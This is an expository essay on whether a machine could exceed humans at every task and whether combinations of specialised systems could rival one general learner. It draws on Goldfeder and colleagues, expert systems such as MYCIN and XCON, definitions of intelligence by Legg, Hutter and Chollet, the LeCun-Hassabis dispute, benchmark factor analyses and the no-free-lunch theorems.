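# Superhuman general intelligence and the alternative of combining specialised systems

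## Two claims and the words they use

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine whose intellectual abilities are at least as broad as a human's. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. They also disagree about whether anyone can build a machine that outdoes people at everything, and whether it would be worth building if a collection of narrower machines could do the same work. Large language models have made this dispute matter in practice. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write software, answer medical questions and solve competition mathematics. Their developers have to decide how much to invest in one broad system and how much in narrow ones.

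People tend to confuse two claims. The *impossibility claim* is that no machine can be better than humans across all tasks. The *specialist claim* is that specialised systems, alone or in combination, can match or beat a single general learner, so it compares ways of building machines rather than machines with people.

Suppose the best human scores 100 on each of a thousand tasks, and the best machine anyone could ever build scores 150 on most of them and 90 on a handful. Then no machine is superhuman (better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions) on every task, and the impossibility claim is true. Whether the specialist claim is also true depends on which kind of system got those scores.

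Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, come closest to holding both claims. They argue that no system with finite resources can perform at or above human level over a very broad range of tasks, and that a system focused on one task will usually beat one that has to cover many. Eric Drexler, who proposes AI services, accepts only the specialist claim. He suggests that a growing collection of task-focused systems could supply what people hope to get from a single superintelligent machine, but he does not call such a machine impossible.

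| | Specialised systems can match or beat one general learner | One general learner beats specialised systems |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can exceed humans at every task | Goldfeder and colleagues, with a large qualification | Consistent, but without an obvious defender: the general learner is the best design and still falls short of people somewhere |
| Some machine can exceed humans at every task | Drexler | The strongest form of the case for training one general learner at scale |

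Goldfeder and colleagues qualify their argument by proposing that the field aim for a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". They leave open the possibility that a machine could learn to beat people at any given human task, while denying that one machine could do everything well at once without further learning. They are therefore much less sceptical than the first half of their argument suggests.

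Someone in the bottom right-hand cell must be confident in scale and also think that specialists with the same computing power would lose. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, probably belongs in the bottom row, because he argued against Yann LeCun (one of Goldfeder's co-authors) that human brains are extremely general. That argument does not settle which column he belongs in, and his company built AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor that Goldfeder and colleagues use as their main example of a successful specialist.

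The claims are logically independent, but anyone who holds both faces a difficulty. If specialists beat humans at every task and a program sent each job to the right one, the result would be an assembled system (several models and tools working together), but it would also be a machine. If it worked, the impossibility claim would be false. Someone who holds both claims therefore has to say that the specialists would leave some tasks uncovered, that some tasks need several skills at once in a way no program can divide among specialists, or that the assembly does not count as one machine. The last reply saves the impossibility claim but makes it much less interesting.

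### How a network learns, and what developers add afterwards

Most systems on either side of this argument are now neural networks. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one affects the other. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, which are more or less random before training.

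Training a language model goes roughly like this. The program feeds the network a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next word. A formula called the loss turns the error into a single number, typically −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct word. A network that gave it 0.5 gets a loss of 0.69; one that gave it 0.01 gets 4.6. Calculus then shows, for each weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight changed slightly, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

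*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the size of the step. The program repeats this over a huge number of examples. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about France, and whatever the network encodes about them is there because it lowered the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives a similar example for images, in which early layers might detect edges and simple shapes and deeper layers might combine them into faces or objects.

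Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

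The result is a base model, which is broadly trained but not yet fitted to any particular use. Post-training is the further training that fits it to one. Developers may show the model worked examples from one field, or they may use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences, or from an automatic check where answers are verifiable, as in mathematics and programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the example of a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images. Such a model is a specialist, but much of its ability comes from general training. If it outperformed its own base model, that would be evidence for specialisation but hardly evidence against general learners.

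Two more ingredients are added only when someone uses the model. The first is test-time compute, the computing power used to produce an answer. A model can use more of it by writing out long intermediate reasoning, or by generating many candidate answers from which a program picks one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube, while one that first wrote out its reasoning considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly answering that it was a coffee bean.

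The harness is the program around the model. It supplies tools such as a web browser, as well as a memory, repeated attempts and a way of selecting among answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls much the same thing "scaffolding". It also distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a product that combines several models of different sizes with web access, content filters and a chat window. Much of what the public knows as one general AI is thus already an assembled system in a loose sense, and a test score may describe the performance of the whole system rather than of any model inside it.

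### Four terms that need fixing

With that vocabulary in place, four terms that people use loosely in this debate can have short definitions.

- A general learner is one system trained on many kinds of data and used for many kinds of task, such as a large language model.
- A specialist model is a model whose data, design or training is concentrated on one task or domain.
- A module is a part with its own function that engineers can develop, choose or replace separately, whether it sits inside a model or in a larger system.
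- Brute force is the gaining of performance mainly from computing power, through search or through training, and not from built-in knowledge of the domain.

The border between general and specialist is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein predictor, under general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to various tasks, including predicting how proteins interact and designing small molecules called cyclic peptides. By the definition above it is a specialist, because it was trained mainly on the structures of biological molecules. Neither classification is wrong, but a claim like "specialists beat general systems at biology" can be true under one definition and false under the other, so it helps to know which one a writer is using.

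The term "brute force" causes a different confusion, because its opposite is built-in knowledge, not specialisation. A specialised chess program that examines millions of positions before each move relies on brute force, and so does a general learner such as a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Goldfeder and colleagues use this distinction to defend their position. They accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to overtake methods based on domain knowledge. They expect that, as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. Experiments would have to test whether it does, but the position is coherent, and evidence that brute force works does not refute it.

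### Experts made of rules

The idea of building intelligence from specialised parts is older than the networks just described. In the 1970s and 1980s, the typical specialised system was an expert system, a program that applied rules people had written. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) traced most of the interesting behaviour of such programs to knowledge that human experts had put into words and programmers had stored explicitly. The programs mostly used ready-made problem-solving tactics rather than reasoning from first principles.

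MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics, is the best-known medical example. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program. They found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of ratings, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists among the physicians and 30% for the student.

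That was the highest mark of the ten prescribers, but the lead was small, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80 against 50 for the best faculty member. A statistical test ruled out that all ten were equally good, but the student scored so far behind the others that the test is weak evidence of differences at the top of the ranking. Yu and colleagues also acknowledged that ten cases is very few. Still, a program from the 1970s did at least as well as the specialists on one narrow decision, working from written case summaries.

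XCON, first called R1, did duller work but had a larger effect. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from hundreds of components, and someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part would go. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recounts building XCON for this task at Carnegie Mellon University after Digital's own attempts with conventional software had failed. The program stored its knowledge as if-then rules. One of them, slightly shortened, reads: if the current job is to place modules, and the chosen module is a terminal interface that has no panel space yet, and a suitable slot is free, then check the panel space.

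In a formal trial in late 1979, the program made 12 mistakes on 50 real orders, all easy to correct. By 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the same savings figure, and both may well come from a single estimate.

The difficulty was maintaining the program. McDermott had guessed that the first prototype, with about 250 rules, contained half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. At that stage he found it straightforward to add a rule once an expert had explained the point. By the mid-1980s the program had 2,500 rules, and Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, judged that maintenance was probably the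 largest cost of an expert system. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that the program had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, and that it worked satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

Part of the reason was that the products kept changing, and part was the method. Each new fact had to be obtained by interviewing an expert and then written as a rule, a difficulty known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The language in which McDermott wrote the first version also checked all the rules at every step and often chose the more specific of two that applied, so a new rule could override an old one that had worked. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) adds that the product knowledge became too much for any one person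 to maintain, and that the XCON project responded by dividing the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. The six thousand rules were about computer cabinets and could not be reused in other fields, such as medicine.

Marvin Minsky of MIT gave the modular idea its most ambitious form in *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book of 270 short essays. He modelled the human mind as a collection of simple, mindless parts, which he called agents, and attributed intelligence to their interactions. These agents were much simpler than MYCIN, which was a complete adviser, competent at one job. Minsky hoped to explain how competence could arise from parts that lack it, whereas combining specialists starts with parts that are already competent. He was proposing a theory of how minds work, not a system whose performance could be tested. Goldfeder and colleagues draw on both ideas when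 they describe the brain as a "system of systems" and recommend building the strongest available specialists and composing them where necessary.

The word "expert" has changed its meaning since then. In an expert system it refers to hand-written rules taken from human experts, whereas today's specialist is mostly a trained network whose parameters no expert dictated. (The "experts" in a mixture-of-experts network are different again, being sub-networks inside a single model.) XCON's history is therefore weak evidence against modern specialists, since its heaviest burden was writing and rewriting rules by hand, which training largely removes. MYCIN's good marks are equally weak evidence in their favour. Modern specialists do still share the problem of a changing world, since a network trained on last year's product catalogue will also make mistakes on this year's orders until someone gives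 it new data.

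## What makes an intelligence general

MYCIN could advise on meningitis and XCON could configure computers, but nobody would call either general. It is much less clear what else a system would need to be general. Some definitions are based on how well a system performs across many tasks, others on how readily it learns new ones, and they also differ on which tasks should count.

### Performance in every computable environment

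The broadest definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed some 70 earlier definitions into one sentence, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history of actions, observations and rewards so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
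- *μ* is an environment, which takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. A game, an exam or a puzzle can take this form.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, counting from the first step.
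- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ(*π*) is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−*K*) halves an environment's weight with each extra bit of description. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for simpler patterns as part of intelligence, and the weights reward that preference on average.

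The weights also penalise specialists heavily. If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20, their weights are about 0.001 and 0.000001. A specialist that collects the full reward in the more complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.000001. A clumsy learner that collects a tenth of the reward in the simpler one scores about 0.0001, a hundred times more.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, picks the action that looks best nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and every possible future before each action, is at the top of the scale. No program can compute *K* in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score for any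 agent. Later work such as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) aims only at estimates. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. Because much of the human brain serves the human senses, they wondered whether people would do that much better than some learning algorithms.

Because Υ is a weighted sum in which complicated tasks carry tiny weights, a machine could outscore every human by a wide margin and still lose to people at many of those tasks. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. Changing it shifts *K* by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But the weights are exponential in *K*, so a shift of only 10 bits can change an environment's weight a thousandfold. This leaves much room for disagreement about which environments are simple.

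### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence. Developers who know the task in advance can produce skill at it by building in knowledge or adding training data. He imagines a table that stores good responses to very many situations and handles a new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, such a table could master any video game but would be no better prepared for anything else.

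OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level needed only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from anything it or its developers had encountered. He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. An image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally, within one known task. A robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee generalises broadly, within one domain. He reserves "generality" for handling entirely new tasks across the whole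 range of human experience.

He thinks even that is general only in a limited sense. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a statistician could calculate a factor for general physical fitness, but it would not predict who could survive on Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or picture four dimensions. They are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest.

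To test his idea, Chollet built ARC, a collection of abstract puzzles that require very little prior knowledge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts to solve it, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so ranking them by accuracy alone leaves out much of what he wanted to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This objection applies less to Chollet's definition, which does not mention puzzles, but someone still has to choose the range of tasks, and Chollet accepts that this choice is subjective.

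### Human breadth, and two axes

Most definitions of AGI in public use take people as the standard, and Goldfeder and colleagues collected several. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors require a machine to match a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. Hassabis has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

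These definitions set quite different standards. A well-educated adult cannot do a surgeon's job or a patent lawyer's, so a machine could meet Hendrycks's definition and fall far short of Hassabis's. Under OpenAI's definition, a machine could still be worse than people at a large minority of paid work. None of the three requires a machine to be better than humans at everything, so AGI in any of these senses could arrive even if the impossibility claim is true.

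Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of general intelligence along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or all important tasks humans can do. They ask whether each definition is feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and conclude that every existing definition fails at least one of these criteria. OpenAI's, for example, would need an ever-growing list of tests.

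Some of these verdicts are debatable. Goldfeder and colleagues class Legg and Hutter's definition as one about performance and call it infeasible, because no finite system could be strong over such a vast range. But a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top, and the lack of a practical test is a stronger objection. The measure also takes more account of learning than they allow. An agent does not know at the start which environment it is in, and rewards count from the first step, so a slow learner loses points. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definitions based on people inconsistent because, they argue, humans are not general. They acknowledge that this may look like a quarrel over semantics, but reply that semantics matter when choosing the goal of a whole field.

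### LeCun and Hassabis

The claim that humans are not general had already caused a public argument in December 2025. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, made it on a podcast called *The Information Bottleneck*, and Hassabis answered on X. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men. LeCun's argument goes roughly like this:

- People use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence.
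- Human intelligence is in fact highly specialised.
- People feel general only because they cannot see the problems that lie beyond them.
- So there is no such thing as general intelligence.

The claim about usage is fair for most public definitions, though not for Legg and Hutter's. Chollet had argued six years earlier that humans are specialised, but he kept the word "general". The claim about blindness is the weakest. In a 2024 lecture at Columbia, LeCun expressed it by saying that the problems we can imagine are the problems we can imagine (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). That is true by definition, so it cannot show that anything important lies beyond what we can imagine. People have also discovered many of their own blind spots, including all those on Chollet's list.

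The conclusion follows only if "general" has to mean unlimited. If generality comes in degrees, humans can be narrow compared with all computable problems and very broad compared with XCON. LeCun objects to the term, but he does not support the impossibility claim. According to Currin, he said in the same lecture that human-level machines were possible and desirable.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, which is how he reads the no-free-lunch theorem. His case for calling brains general rests on two further premises:

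- The architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
- Human brains, and large AI models, are approximately Turing machines and so have this kind of architecture.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program that any other computer can run. A home computer from the 1980s could do the same if someone kept adding memory, and nobody would call that computer intelligent. Running any program is also different from learning any program, because a learner has to find the program first. The comparison with Turing machines therefore does not support the premise about learning, which needs separate support.

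The line between general and universal intelligence is also less clear than Hassabis suggests. His "anything computable" covers the same range of environments as Legg and Hutter's formula, but he doesn't require the system to do well within any particular time. His other definition, about human cognitive tasks, covers a much narrower range and does require performance. His colleague Shane Legg, who co-authored the formula, has also used a more modest target. The Decoder reports that in the same month Legg said a "minimal AGI" able to handle many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028.

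In their 2026 reply to Hassabis, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. Their main argument is that even if they were, people could handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, because their memory, time and attention are finite. Arithmetic supports this argument, since there are 2^(2^*n*) ways of assigning a yes or a no to every combination of *n* yes-or-no inputs. To be able to store any one of them for *n* = 60, a system would need 2^60 bits of memory, or about 144 petabytes, and each further input doubles the requirement.

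This is correct, but it applies to every physical machine, and nearly all of those assignments are useless, patternless tables. Hassabis had also already conceded that finite systems specialise. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call a mind general for what it could learn with unlimited resources or for what it manages with the resources it has. Neither definition determines whether a machine can beat people at everything people do. LeCun's account of human specialisation makes that seem easier in areas such as arithmetic and harder in areas such as movement and perception, where he thinks robots still cannot match a cat.

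### Magnus Carlsen beside a chess program

Both sides discuss Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player ever. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does. They infer that he is good only by human standards and that humans in general are bad at chess. On the podcast, LeCun explained that humans are bad at it because looking ahead means exploring a branching tree of moves, and brains are too slow and have too little memory for that. Hassabis replied that although Carlsen has finite memory and limited time, it is incredible what he can do with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering, and amazing that humans invented chess at all.

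The example shows that the best human play is far from the best possible play. It shows little about generality, which concerns how many things a mind can do, not how well it does them. It is also an odd choice for people who want to judge intelligence by the ability to learn, because Carlsen had to learn chess from nothing, whereas engineers gave Deep Blue its search method. Chollet uses chess to make nearly the opposite point. He argues that a person who plays well must have a general ability to acquire skills, since nobody is born knowing the game, but that a strong program may have no such ability. Legg and Hutter add that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

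Carlsen's example also raises problems for Hassabis's position. Inventing chess and building airliners took many people many generations, so these achievements are weak evidence about what one brain can do. The Turing-machine argument also implies that Carlsen can already play as well as any program, because with enough paper and time he could carry out its instructions by hand. At one position per second, working through a million positions for a single move would take him more than eleven days without sleep. An ability that nobody could ever use is not much of an ability, so the objection about finite time and memory seems right here.

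### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a goal. An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any human task, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure SAI by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They do not define "useful", but mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria.

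They regard Chollet's definition as the closest to their own. They object to his calling the result general and to his advice to benchmark progress against human intelligence, although someone would still have to measure human performance to know whether a system had exceeded it. A difference that may matter more is that Chollet corrects for what a system knew beforehand, which a measure of speed alone does not do. A model that has already read thousands of pages of tax law will master a new tax form quickly, but its speed could reflect that prior knowledge rather than an ability to learn well.

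| Range of tasks | The system can learn them | The system can already do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything computable | Hassabis, replying to LeCun | Legg and Hutter, with credit for fast learning |
| Anything humans can do | Chollet | Hassabis's other definition |
| Economically valuable human work | | OpenAI's charter (most of it) |
| Anything humans can do, plus useful tasks they cannot | SAI | |

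SAI requires a wider range of tasks and a higher level of skill than most versions of AGI. It is less strict only in that the system need not have all its skills at once. For software this difference is small, because the owner of one such system could train copies of it on different tasks and combine them into a system that beats people at everything they do. This might be very expensive, since every task would need its own training and the definition sets no limit on how long adapting may take. Still, SAI differs from what others call general intelligence mainly in how the skills are stored and when the system acquires them, and much less in what machines would eventually be able to do.

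### The common factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists can study general intelligence without choosing between these definitions. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single factor, *g*, explains the pattern. Researchers now do the same with language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, and report the share of the total variation it accounts for. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. With five tests, the share would be 20% if they were unrelated and 60% if every pair correlated at 0.5.

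*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with the 40–50% that Ilić and Gignac give for people. Larger models scored higher on the factor, with diminishing returns. Some of the agreement between test scores may be due to models sharing the same base, because Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates partly by comparing names, which would miss related models with different names. They also left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only acquired knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts their single factor with the three that another team found in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling).

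Another complication is that newer models are better at nearly everything, so comparing old models with new ones produces high correlations whatever the cause. Krakauer estimated that most of the common factor remains after removing the trend over release dates. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the factor explained 90% of the variance before this adjustment and 77% after it.

He also argues that the factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released after September 2024. Krakauer accepts that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. When he adds models one at a time to a growing sample, the share stays above 90%.

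The negative correlations that Krakauer also cites as a sign of hidden specialisation largely result from removing the common factor. Most of the correlations left after this step are negative, with an average of −0.24. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero, and five quantities with similar spread that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like. The pairs that remain positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

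The research organisation Epoch AI relies on the common factor for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind the index, which places the capabilities of AI models and the difficulties of benchmarks on a single scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* stresses that distances on such a scale, like those on the IQ scale, depend on the assumptions of the statistical model used. The benchmarks rank AI models fairly consistently, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Epoch AI reports 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, though its notes on method swap these two figures.

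Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, however, finds that the main factor explains only about half of the variance across a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. It also describes a second, much smaller factor, "Claudiness". Models that score high on this factor are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is named after Anthropic's Claude because the top five models were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 was at the other end. The factor is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

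Epoch AI considers two explanations for the main factor. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may be paying to improve all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters greatly for the specialist claim, because in the second case a general model is closer to a bundle of specialists that share one set of weights. Epoch AI thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for separate abilities. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries, though it allows that such training may also transfer to other fields.

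Both analyses use models released before 2026, so conclusions about the unevenness of this year's models are partly inference. If developers are still adding skills field by field, differences like Claudiness should persist and shift with developers' priorities. The method would also miss the unevenness that matters most here, which is in tasks that every model fails. Scores on such a task do not vary between models, so they cannot correlate with scores on other tasks. The common factor could therefore explain nearly all the variance even if every model remained worse than people at the same few tasks, and those few would be enough to support the impossibility claim.

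## The no-free-lunch theorem and what it rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no system can do everything well. They summarise the theorem as meaning that no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem. The name covers two results, one about learning from examples, which David Wolpert published in 1996, and one about search, which he and William Macready published in 1997. Both concern performance averaged over every possible problem, with each problem given equal weight. Most of the disagreement about what the theorems mean for AI is about that average.

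### Three inputs and eight functions

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considered a learner that receives some inputs with their correct labels and has to label the rest. He counted only errors on inputs outside the training data, since a learner could get the others right by memorising them. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and labels, the labels contain no noise, and every function from inputs to labels is equally likely to be the true one. Then for any training data *d* and any two learning algorithms *A* and *B*,

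E(error | *d*, *A*) = E(error | *d*, *B*)

where E(error) is the expected share of wrong labels on the remaining inputs. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short proof that with *k* possible labels this share is always 1 − 1/*k*. That means 50% errors with two labels and 90% with ten, which is no better than guessing.

An example with three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, shows why. There are 2³ = 8 possible functions. The learner receives the labels of inputs 1 and 2 and has to predict the label of input 3. The table compares three rules: "repeat" predicts the same label as input 2, "switch" predicts the opposite label, and "always 1" predicts 1 whatever the data.

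| True labels of inputs 1, 2, 3 | Repeat | Switch | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right | right |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 011 | right | wrong | right |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right | right |
| 110 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 111 | right | wrong | right |

If the learner receives the labels 1 and 1, only 110 and 111 still fit, so predicting either 0 or 1 is right for one of these functions and wrong for the other. The same is true for each of the other three pairs of labels. A prediction rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules, and each is right for exactly four of the eight functions.

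The general proof works the same way. For every function that fits the data and gives some unseen input the label 0, another gives it the label 1 and agrees everywhere else. More data does not help with the inputs that remain unseen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a case with eight inputs in which the learner receives six labels, leaving four functions that fit. Whatever the learner predicts for the last two inputs, it gets both right under one function, one right under two functions, and neither right under the fourth.

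Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that try inputs one at a time in search of, say, the lowest cost. The sets of inputs and costs are again finite, and only visits to new inputs count. For any two search algorithms,

Σ E(*Φ* | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ E(*Φ* | *f*, *m*, *B*), summed over every possible cost function *f*

Here *m* is the number of inputs tried and *Φ* is any score calculated from the costs found. The eight functions illustrate this too. Whatever order an algorithm tries the inputs in, it finds a label of 1 on the first try in four functions, on the second in two, on the third in one, and never in 000. A method that moves towards higher costs is therefore as good on average at finding low costs as one that moves towards lower costs.

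### From the theorem to specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues first use the theorem against generality. They argue that a truly general system is not feasible because it would have to be strong at anything computable, and no algorithm is best at every problem.

"Anything computable" does include all the functions in Wolpert's average, because a program could store any function on a finite set of inputs as a table. But a definition of general intelligence does not have to weight those functions equally, as Wolpert's average does. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments far more weight than complicated ones, so agents can differ widely in their scores and the theorem does not apply.

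The theorem is even less of a problem for definitions based on human abilities. "Repeat" beats "switch" on 000, 011, 100 and 111. If those were the only functions anyone needed, "repeat" would be the better choice despite its failures on the other four. Similarly, a machine could beat people at every human task and still be no better on average, because it would do worse on patternless problems that nobody needs to solve. Wolpert applies his theorem to scientists as well as programs, so if all problems are weighted equally, people have no advantage over machines.

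They also use the theorem to argue that specialised algorithms outperform general ones. They write, correctly, that an algorithm succeeds by fitting its target problem, but the theorem gives specialised algorithms no advantage over general ones. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this with performance curves for several classifiers, including a general-purpose one, and the area under every curve is the same. Combining specialised systems doesn't help. A program that sends each problem to one of a hundred specialised systems is itself a rule that turns data into predictions, so with two labels it is also right half the time.

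Concluding from the theorem that specialists always win requires the further assumption that a learner that fits one field well must fit other fields badly. This is true of some pairs of fields. For example, if "repeat" is right for every function in one field and "switch" is right for every function in another, no rule that ignores which field it is in can master both. But if the two fields share the same regularities, one set of assumptions will work for both.

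Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. They describe this as a different framing of the theorem, but it is a separate argument, since neither theorem mentions energy and Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude measures such as running time. The argument also assumes that energy spent on one task doesn't help with the others. People do only finitely many tasks, so each task's share need not approach zero.

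### The world is not a uniform draw

People usually reply to the theorem that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible functions. Wolpert has never claimed that they are, and in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) he stresses that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and does not advocate it. In his view, some algorithms work because they are well aligned with the problems they are used on.

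Wolpert adds that it isn't enough to show that the distribution is uneven. Suppose that in the example 000 and 001 each have a probability of 45%, and the other six functions share the remaining 10% equally. The distribution is far from uniform, but the third label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, whichever two labels the learner receives. Someone who defends an algorithm has to show that the world is uneven in a way that suits that algorithm. Wolpert also proves that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the problem from functions to distributions, because he has given no reason to treat all distributions alike. They think the burden of proof is on him, and that seems right if he wants to conclude that all algorithms are equally good. It is less clear that their reply helps someone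 who has to choose an algorithm.

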